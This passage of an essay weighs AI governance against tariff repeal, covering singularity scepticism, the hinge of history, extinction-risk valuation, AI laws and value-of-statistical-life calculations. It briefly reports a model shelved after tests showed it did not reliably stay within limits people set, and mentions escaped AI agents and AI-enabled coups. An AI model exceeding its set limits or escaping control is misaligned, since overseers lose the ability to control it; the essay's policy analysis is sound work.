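People could also lose influence without any coup. A speculative paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), describes a future in which urgent, emotional issues keep taking attention from slower ones. Agencies lose the expertise to plan ahead, even though nobody cuts their budgets, and AI systems keep allocating resources by the values people gave them at the start. Something like this may already affect the choice between the two packages, since a tariff shows up in prices and a missing safety test does not. But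 the paper treats the outcome as inevitable, which is too strong, because central banks and nuclear regulators have kept long-range expertise through decades of short-term politics.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any single period will settle the future. They think AI will spread as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* separates new methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them, such as code editors, and from the slower changes people make to use those products. Each stage takes time, so he expects the full effects to unfold over decades. If he is right, governments can correct mistakes as they find them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he and Kapoor cite evidence, which the journalist Derek Thompson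 also accepts, that US growth has been ordinary, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. Both sides would have predicted an ordinary labour market in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. Slow adoption would partly protect against a coup. Plotters who already control a powerful system can act at once, but they can't replace an army with AI until the army has adopted it, which would probably take years and be hard to hide.

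The philosopher David Thorstad attacks a more extreme idea, that self-improving AI will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, shows how much growth this would take. In one model by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

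- Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took so many more researchers that each achieved about one-eighteenth as much.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the process is only ten times faster.
- Chips run into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms.
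- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in chess, weather forecasting and protein folding.

He also recalls a model from 1960 that extrapolated population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. (The predicted date was November 13, which has now passed.)

Thorstad asked his opponents for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had supplied one. METR's measure of task length, first published the following year, is a candidate because it has doubled every few months, but it isn't decisive. A system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent. Spending on AI has also grown exponentially, so the trend could slow when spending growth does.

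However, AI could have lasting outcomes without a singularity. In the coup scenario, AI only has to do the work of soldiers and officials about as well as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years by speeding up research. Thorstad's bottleneck would slow that down, but if AI made nine-tenths of research instantaneous, a century of progress would still take only ten years, leaving legislatures little time to keep up.

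### Whether this is an unusually influential time

Even if AI could determine the long-run future, people today might be poorly placed to affect the outcome. MacAskill (2022), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, defines the *influentialness* of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. This depends on what people know, so a time can be pivotal without being influential. For example, a hunter-gatherer might have been able to change all later history but had no way of knowing it.

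MacAskill compares spending now with saving for later. At a real return of 5%, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the world economy grows sevenfold over the same period. Spending today is better only if today's opportunities are good enough to outweigh that growth. MacAskill doubts that today's opportunities are the best ever, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if, of all the people who will ever live, those alive now had the most influence. He also argues that people's ability to shape events has risen through history and will probably keep rising. He concludes that this century may be unusually influential but is unlikely to be the most influential.

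The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's argument from coincidence depends on a formulation of the claim that its supporters haven't traditionally used. Another argument that the present is unusually important is that today's rate of economic growth can't continue indefinitely, so a period of such rapid change must be rare. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill has some sympathy with this argument but thinks it may show only that the most important time falls somewhere in the next few thousand years. Fast growth may even reduce people's influence over the future, since rapid change makes plans go out of date.

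For a government choosing between AI and tariffs, an hour spent on AI could do more good than an hour spent on trade even if this century isn't the most influential in history. A legislature also can't follow MacAskill's advice to philanthropists to invest their resources for later use, because it can't save unused floor time.

Congress can wait to write an AI law until it knows more. MacAskill gives an example in which one person has a 60% chance of using resources well and somebody later has an 80% chance, so the first should pass them on. Suppose Congress has a 60% chance of writing a good AI law now and a later Congress would have an 80% chance, but advanced AI may settle the matter before the later Congress acts. Waiting is then better only if the chance of being too late is below 25%, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Someone who expects advanced AI by 2032 should therefore act sooner than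 someone who expects it in 2050, even if they agree about how little anyone knows.

### What surviving this century is worth

Advocates of reducing extinction risk often say that doing so has astronomical value because humanity could last for millions of years. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that high risk undermines this argument. His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that every century has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r.

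If humanity survives this century's risk, the value it can then expect is

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

If r is the risk each century and v is the value of a century, the chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, and the expected value of the future without the policy is (1 − r)v/r. If a policy eliminates this century's risk but leaves later risks alone, survival this century is certain and the expected value is v/r. The policy therefore adds r × v/r = v, the value of one century.

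If the risk is the same in every century, the benefit of abolishing it for one century does not depend on how high it is. Abolishing a 20% risk adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, but humanity can then expect only about five more centuries. Abolishing a 2% risk adds only two points, but humanity can then expect about 50 more.

| Risk in every century | Value expected after surviving this one | Gain from abolishing this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 points |
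|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 50v | v | 0.05v |
| 0.2% | 500v | v | 0.5v |

The last column shows that someone who thinks the risk is high in every century should put a lower value on a 0.1-point cut than an optimist does, because on that view the danger never passes. Pessimists can still more easily believe that a law would achieve a given cut.

More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If a century's value is proportional to its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5v. If every century is worth v but people could cut the risk by a tenth in all of them, the gain would be about 0.56v.

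Reducing risk this century has a very large payoff only if risk falls later. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation with dangerous new technology passes through a *time of perils* and is fairly safe if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, and eliminating its risk is worth 200v. The dangerous period has to be short, though. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries, counting this one, eliminating this century's risk is worth about 28v, and if it stays there for 20 centuries, about 4v.

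Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that risk will fall so far. A reader of his *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that engineers routinely reduce the chance of failure by even larger factors, and that civilisation ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane, especially when people are trying to protect it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can crash-test an aeroplane but not a civilisation. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a better reply, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to feel sure either way about whether humanity will survive for a billion years. Such uncertainty strengthens the case for reducing risk. If there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, abolishing this century's risk is worth about 21v, nearly all of it from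 the less likely case.

AI makes the question harder because it might end the dangerous period. It could help people prevent pandemics and wars, or support a government so stable that nothing threatens it. The constant-risk model also limits how bad lock-in can be. If civilisation has a 20% chance of ending each century, a tyranny would last about five centuries on average, however well it controls its subjects.

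None of this does much to strengthen the case for the tariff repeal. If v is worth very roughly 100 years' GDP and the risk is a constant 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 500 years' GDP. A law that cut the risk of extinction by 0.006 percentage points, or about one in 17,000, would then match the 3% of a year's GDP that the repeal was worth in the original calculation. Thorstad's own comparison uses a much smaller cut. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more than reducing this century's risk by one part in a trillion. His argument is a good reason to stop calling the stakes astronomical, but AI governance can still be worth more than a tariff repeal if it has any measurable effect on the risk.

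### What AI governance has achieved so far

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that develop general-purpose models to document them, and those with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

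California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to AP, the voluntary accord that chief executives signed with Trump covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

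Voluntary pledges have weakened as competition has grown. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may just lose the market to a less careful rival. It is also the best argument for a law, which can bind the rivals too, at least within one country.

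There is some evidence that testing changes decisions. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. But OpenAI ran those tests and made the decision itself, so the case doesn't show that outside auditors would have found the problem or that a company would have listened to them. Testing can also cause accidents, as when the Hugging Face break-in began during a test.

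There is evidence that governments can pass AI laws and that companies sometimes act on test results, but nobody has measured how much either reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The assumption that package B removes 1% of that risk is therefore a guess. Economists can compare tariff changes in 151 countries over half a century, whereas companies have had to comply with the main AI laws for less than two years, and the worst outcomes those laws guard against have never happened.

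Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason to expect little from laws that try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to some extent, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, since developers everywhere know the main techniques and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A ban on releasing a model may therefore delay access to its capabilities by a few months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report security flaws, and using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends this approach to slower and more diffuse harms.

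A few months could still be valuable if defenders use them to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. They also say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Package B falls mostly within this common ground, since it includes no power to shut a system down or block its release. Sceptics about superintelligence therefore have less reason to oppose it than to oppose a licensing law, but there is also less reason to expect large effects from it.

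### How AI rules could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their original essay that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They mean that such measures would worsen the harms that earlier technologies also brought, such as inequality. Large companies can absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones, so a strict law may leave a few firms in control of AI. Thresholds such as the $500 million in revenue in the kill-switch bill reduce this problem, but they also exempt small companies with dangerous models.

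Governments can abuse power too. In the 1990s US officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each advance in AI will bring demands for further controls, until governments have permanent authority over what people may build and publish. Freitas-Groff's evidence that narrowly passed laws tend to stay in force for decades strengthens this worry.

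Testing itself may concentrate power. If only one agency sees the most capable models before release, its staff gain the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors consider dangerous. Josh Gottheimer's proposal to give the job to the National Security Agency increases this danger because the agency also conducts surveillance, even if he is right that outside testers lack the necessary skills and clearances. Using several testers and publishing their results would reduce the danger but also make secrets harder to keep.

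Delay may be package B's most expensive harm. Suppose advanced AI would permanently raise output by 10%, and package B delays that gain by one month. The delay would cost about 0.8% of a year's GDP, more than twice the value of repealing the July duties if they would otherwise lapse in 2030. To offset this cost, package B would have to cut the chance of the century-long loss by a further 0.08 percentage points. A mandatory review before every release would impose a cost of this kind, unlike an incident-reporting rule that delays nothing.

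Other critics think the long-run argument takes attention away from people AI is already harming. Thorstad cites a panel of AI researchers who complained that their field dwelt on radical long-term outcomes, and suggests concentrating on biased systems, opaque decisions and disrupted labour markets, where the evidence is better. He adds that belief in a singularity helped move charitable money away from global health. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, he argued for working on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarian government.

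His point about money is convincing, since money a foundation spends on one cause can't go to another. The evidence that attention is limited in the same way is weaker. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about bias or misinformation. Congress has limited time, however, so it may still have to choose between issues.

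Policymakers don't always have to choose between present and future, because some measures help with both. If the law defines incidents broadly enough, incident reports can reveal biased hiring systems as well as escaped AI agents. According to the legal review site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The Global Priorities Institute similarly argues that people can worry about the largest risks from AI without being longtermists, because ordinary cost-benefit reasoning may justify the concern.

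### What trade policy cannot reach

The claim that trade measures have no comparable reach is fairly secure for package A but less so for trade policy as a whole. Repealing the July duties might raise or lower the risk of war. A tariff on chips might matter a great deal in the long run, but mainly by changing who develops AI and how fast, so it is hardly a competing priority to AI governance.

A lasting effect on growth is the more serious challenge. A 1% chance that repeal adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth for a century is worth 5% of a year's GDP, while Package B is worth only 1% of a year's GDP if it cuts the chance of the century-long loss by 0.1 percentage points. But anyone who counts unlikely growth effects should also count unlikely extinctions. Even if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth the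 same 5%. A 1% chance of so large a growth effect is also a very generous assumption for duties whose estimated long-run cost is 0.1% of GDP.

Advanced AI would also make the effects of most trade measures end sooner. Tariffs influence which country makes a product largely by offsetting differences in costs, including wages. If machines did most of the work, wages would matter much less, and companies would have new reasons to move their factories, whatever Congress had decided about the July duties. A forecaster who expects this by 2035 should count less than a decade of gains from a repeal in 2027, even if the repeal stayed in force much longer.

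## Cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

Someone who gives future generations no weight can still worry about advanced AI, because a bad enough catastrophe would kill people alive today. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death when they decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the money. Applying that price to AI risk shows whether an AI testing law could be as valuable as a tariff repeal, counting only the benefits to people alive today.

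### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on reductions in the risk of death using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). Analysts estimate how much people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying this year by a small amount, often about one in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for that reduction, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The VSL is then $10 million, which doesn't describe what any particular person's life is worth.

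Analysts can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or infer it from what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Both methods have limits, since survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and wage studies work only if workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken safer ones.

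### A package against three kinds of catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all. They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

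The calculation has four steps:

1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so if everyone is equally exposed, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
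4. If the government pays the whole cost at the start and the benefit arrives ten years later, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the package is worth $517 billion even to someone who ignores everyone born later. That is still well above its $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious inputs. With the main value of a statistical life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

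The benefit is proportional to the cut in risk, so on the cautious inputs the package breaks even if it cuts risk by 0.1 × 400/646, or about 0.062 percentage points. Counting only people alive in 2025 raises the break-even cut to 0.077 points, while using the main VSL and a 3% discount rate lowers it to 0.025 points.

Population figures, discount rates and VSLs come from statistics or official guidance. The cost is partly a judgement, since it combines budget requests with rough ceilings. The estimated reduction in risk is entirely a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in what we are unsure about, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in one in every 1,000. They think this is a low bar. Whether the bar is low depends on the risk without the package, for which they mostly use Toby Ord's estimates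 for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the package would have to remove about a thirtieth of it to break even. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third.

The result is also weaker evidence for AI spending than it seems, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost and pandemics for about $300 billion. The pandemic spending would be worthwhile even if nothing worse than COVID-19 ever happened. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than those measures cost. The past frequency of AI disasters can't justify the AI spending in the same way, but on the same cautious inputs, $10 billion pays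 for itself if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 65,000. The $10 billion covers research and governance work, but not the costs that new rules would impose on AI companies and their customers.

### How much a selfish country would spend

The growth economist Charles Jones asks a broader question. Suppose a country cares only about its living citizens and expects AI to be developed whatever it does. How much should it spend on making AI safer? Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the idea that the last dollar spent on safety should do as much good as it would if people consumed it. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, this gives

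s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01 and sets the risk at 1% over the next two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

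Jones's full model no longer treats the effectiveness of spending as fixed. It assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now and that no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, recommended spending falls to 5.9% of GDP. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs recommended at least 1%.

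In 33.1% of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Jones calculates that in the baseline case, the country should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending a year's GDP removes only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half.

These percentages look far too high for the inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. Each person's risk of death would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at the official value of $10 million per life. The country would therefore spend about four times the official value for each life saved.

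The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in Jones's draft of March 2025. Spending a given share of GDP for ten years instead of one buys ten times as much safety and costs ten times as much. Jones counts all of the safety but only a tenth of the cost, because he measures the value of life in single years of consumption and the spending as a share of a ten-year period. With consistent units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The rough formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, which comes to 0.18% a year when spread over a decade. In the abstract of the chapter he later published, Jones still says that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

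This doesn't show that safety spending is a waste, because the assumption about effectiveness is as much of a guess as before. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP, or about $29 trillion, cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut the risk they consider by 0.1 points, which makes each dollar nearly 30 times as effective. Some difference makes sense, since their package covers three dangers and starts with the cheapest measures, but neither figure comes from data. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) also made the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. If the government spent that much every year for ten years, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.03 points to be worth the cost. That seems possible if the risk is 1%, and the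 mistake in the units doesn't affect this calculation.

### Set beside the cost of tariffs

| Item | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Best safety spending, Jones's baseline | 15.8% |
| Best safety spending, average of Jones's simulations | 8.1% |
| Jones's rough formula, spread over ten years | 0.18% |
| Shulman and Thornley's whole package | 0.14% |
| Long-run loss from all current US tariffs (York and Durante) | 0.4% |
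| Long-run loss from the July 2026 duties (York and Durante) | 0.1% |
| Federal AI evaluation under the draft AI bill | 0.0003% |

The rows measure different things, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. The tariff figures are losses that repealing the tariffs would avoid at little cost to the economy. The safety figures are sums that a country would have to give up, which is worthwhile only if it gains enough safety in return.

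A fairer comparison values both policies in years of GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion, or 118 years' GDP. That is far more than the ten years' GDP at stake in the original break-even calculation, which left out deaths. If the July duties would otherwise lapse in 2030, repealing them is worth about 0.35% of a year's GDP. Package B, the AI testing law, matches that if it reduces the chance of everyone's death by 0.003 percentage points, or one in 34,000. To match the original estimate for the repeal, 3% of a year's GDP, it would have to reduce that chance by 0.025 points. These figures are illustrative and undiscounted. If the catastrophe were ten years away, discounting at 3% would raise both required reductions by about a third, and discounting at 7% would double them.

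AI governance can compete with a tariff repeal even if we count only the benefits to people alive today. A law that cut a 1% risk of extinction by one-hundredth, or 0.01 percentage points, would be worth about three times as much as repealing the July duties, but less than half as much as the larger repeal. People who put the risk of extinction this century at one in 10,000 would reach a different answer, because a law would have to eliminate that risk entirely to cut it by 0.01 points.

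### The cost of caution

Besides postponing extra output, a law that slows AI down could mean that some people die before AI's benefits reach them. Jones studied this trade-off in an earlier model, which leaves out safety spending and calculates how much risk of extinction is worth accepting in return for faster growth.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes, in its simplest model, that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People decide how many years to use it, and growth stops when they switch it off. Because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000 compared with $40,000.

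How soon the ratio climbs from six to ten depends on η, the curvature of utility in the Ramsey formula, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 1, the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years of AI and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, the ratio reaches ten once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries an extinction risk of about 4%. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using AI when the ratio reaches five. Because the ratio is already six, they should never start using it.

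When η is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. If death scores zero and an average American life today scores six, even infinite wealth raises the score only to seven, so the average American has little reason to risk death for more wealth. When η is 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, and a large enough gain in wealth can justify almost any risk.

In Jones's second version, people make one irreversible choice about whether to deploy AI. If they don't, the economy grows by 2% a year. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

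| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose their value the way extra possessions do. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If future years are also discounted by 1% a year, their value falls by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, and a life is worth a third more. Death from AI is no worse for the person who dies than death from cancer, so someone offered this improvement would benefit on average as long as the chance of dying in the attempt is below 25%.

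The right curvature, η, remains unsettled. Jones finds the results for an η of 1 or less unappealing, since they allow any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. But Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, reports that studies of how the VSL rises with income point to an η of about 0.3 to 0.8. (The date on the slides must be wrong, since they discuss Jones's 2025 draft.) Those values would justify even bigger gambles than those in the top row of the table. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious result for AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. If wellbeing has a ceiling and nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, a government acting for everyone may prefer not to develop such AI. Even without a ceiling, they find that the government should pay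 a great deal to reduce the risk.

For package B, the possibility of longer lives matters more than growth. Suppose AI would halve the number of deaths in the United States as soon as it arrived, and the law delayed it by a month. On Jones's death rates, about 140,000 more people would die because of the delay, or 0.04% of the population. To offset this, the law would have to cut the chance of everyone's death by 0.04 percentage points, more than ten times the cut it needs to match the repeal of the July duties. The assumption is extreme because medicines take years to test, and many of those 140,000 people would be old and would gain less than a full lifetime. But the example shows why someone who counts only living people may want AI sooner than a longtermist, who can regard a month's delay as trivial compared with the rest of history.

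In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future, as longtermists do, lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too and the population keeps growing. That conclusion depends on adding up everyone's wellbeing, as the total view does.

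*The AI Dilemma*, an extension of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines pauses. It assumes that AI brings 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that six months of safety work would lower that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most of the cases it examines, the pause does more harm than good because it delays the benefits. The pause is worthwhile when extra money stays valuable as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the safety work achieves the larger reduction. The losses are at most about 0.4% of the value of the future, while the largest gain is over 3%. The extension also allows for ordinary growth after people switch AI off, which makes running AI for long less attractive.

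### What democracies will accept

Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis partly because they think governments can't act on the best-known longtermist argument. On that argument, it would be such an overwhelming loss if future people never existed that almost any sacrifice is worthwhile for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. Governments could pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky fields, and build underground colonies whose residents never left. To fund this, they would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. A government that tried would lose most of its supporters, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable. Cost-benefit analysis instead starts from what citizens would pay to protect themselves.

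They also think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and monitoring for pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later measures add less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. Halving the other one afterwards lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

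Shelters where a small group could survive and rebuild are the main exception, since they would save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. At $5 a year for each American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. They think longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but shouldn't press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

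Ord denies that longtermism leads to extreme demands. Many people think that all human beings matter equally without concluding that a government may impose unlimited sacrifices on its citizens to help foreigners. Longtermists can accept similar limits on what the present owes the future. Some people may also want to prevent extinction out of loyalty to the 10,000 generations before them, a reason that doesn't depend on counting future lives. Ord's own proposals are modest. In *The Precipice* (2020) he suggested raising spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from under 0.001% of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

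Ord's critics replied that these arguments don't tell a finance ministry how much to spend. A ministry needs to know how much risk each billion dollars must remove, and a duty to past generations doesn't provide that figure. Ord seems right that longtermism doesn't require extreme sacrifices, and his critics are right that a budget needs a cut-off. But cost-benefit analysis can also recommend too much spending. Jones's baseline gives future generations no weight, yet it recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year, far more than Ord proposed and more than any democracy would vote for. The recommended amount depends at least as much on the assumed risk and the assumed effectiveness of the spending as on whose welfare is counted.

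### Pricing everyone's death

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small, separate risks that people can weigh against a pay rise. It can't apply unchanged to large risks, since hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At that rate, avoiding even a 1% risk would cost $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. As people give up more of their income, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to them, so they would pay less per unit of risk avoided.

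In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) questions whether the death of everyone is simply the sum of individual deaths. She estimates that the $3 billion the United States has spent on tracking and deflecting asteroids cut the chance of its population being wiped out over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Either people care less about extinction than the VSL implies, or they find it hard to think about such small probabilities and so put little pressure on Congress. A 2023 Pew poll supports the second explanation, since only 9% of Americans said NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. The low figure might also mean that the first few measures were cheap. If later ones would cost much more per life, Congress could value lives at well over $750,000 and still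 have stopped where it did.

The VSL also treats the death of an 80-year-old and that of a child as equal losses. Shulman and Thornley's result looks less secure if years of healthy life are priced instead. At $100,000 a year, their 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that medical researchers often cite, the cut is worth half that, which is less than the package costs. They argue that the lower figure is out of date because nobody has adjusted it for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s.

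A single national price also doesn't reflect disagreement between rich and poor. In Jones's simple model with η at 2, a person on average consumption values a year of life at six times that consumption. Someone with twice the average has a ratio of 13, which is above the stopping point of ten, and so would refuse to use AI. Someone with half the average has a ratio of 2.5 and would run AI for about 11 years, accepting an 11% risk of extinction. Poorer countries have similar reasons to hurry, and Chevalier warns that they might speed up their own AI development if rich countries slowed down. Everyone also benefits when one country reduces the risk of extinction, so each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others. Shulman and Thornley see the same problem as a reason for governments to share the costs, which would make more measures worth funding.

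Uncertainty about the probabilities could be a reason to spend more on safety. Lashkari suggests that people may dislike not knowing the odds, and may want the policy that does best under the most pessimistic odds they find believable. But he doubts that anyone can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposed safety measures affect both. If so, paying for safety would also bring some of the delay that Jones modelled separately.

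These calculations include little detail about how the money would be spent. Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year, nearly 28,000 times the $84 million that IFP thinks the federal AI centre needs for all its assigned work. Even 0.18% of GDP is more than 600 times that amount. Nobody knows whether safety researchers could use such sums, or whether most of the money would just raise their salaries. Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety, because AI companies don't bear the risks they impose on everyone else.

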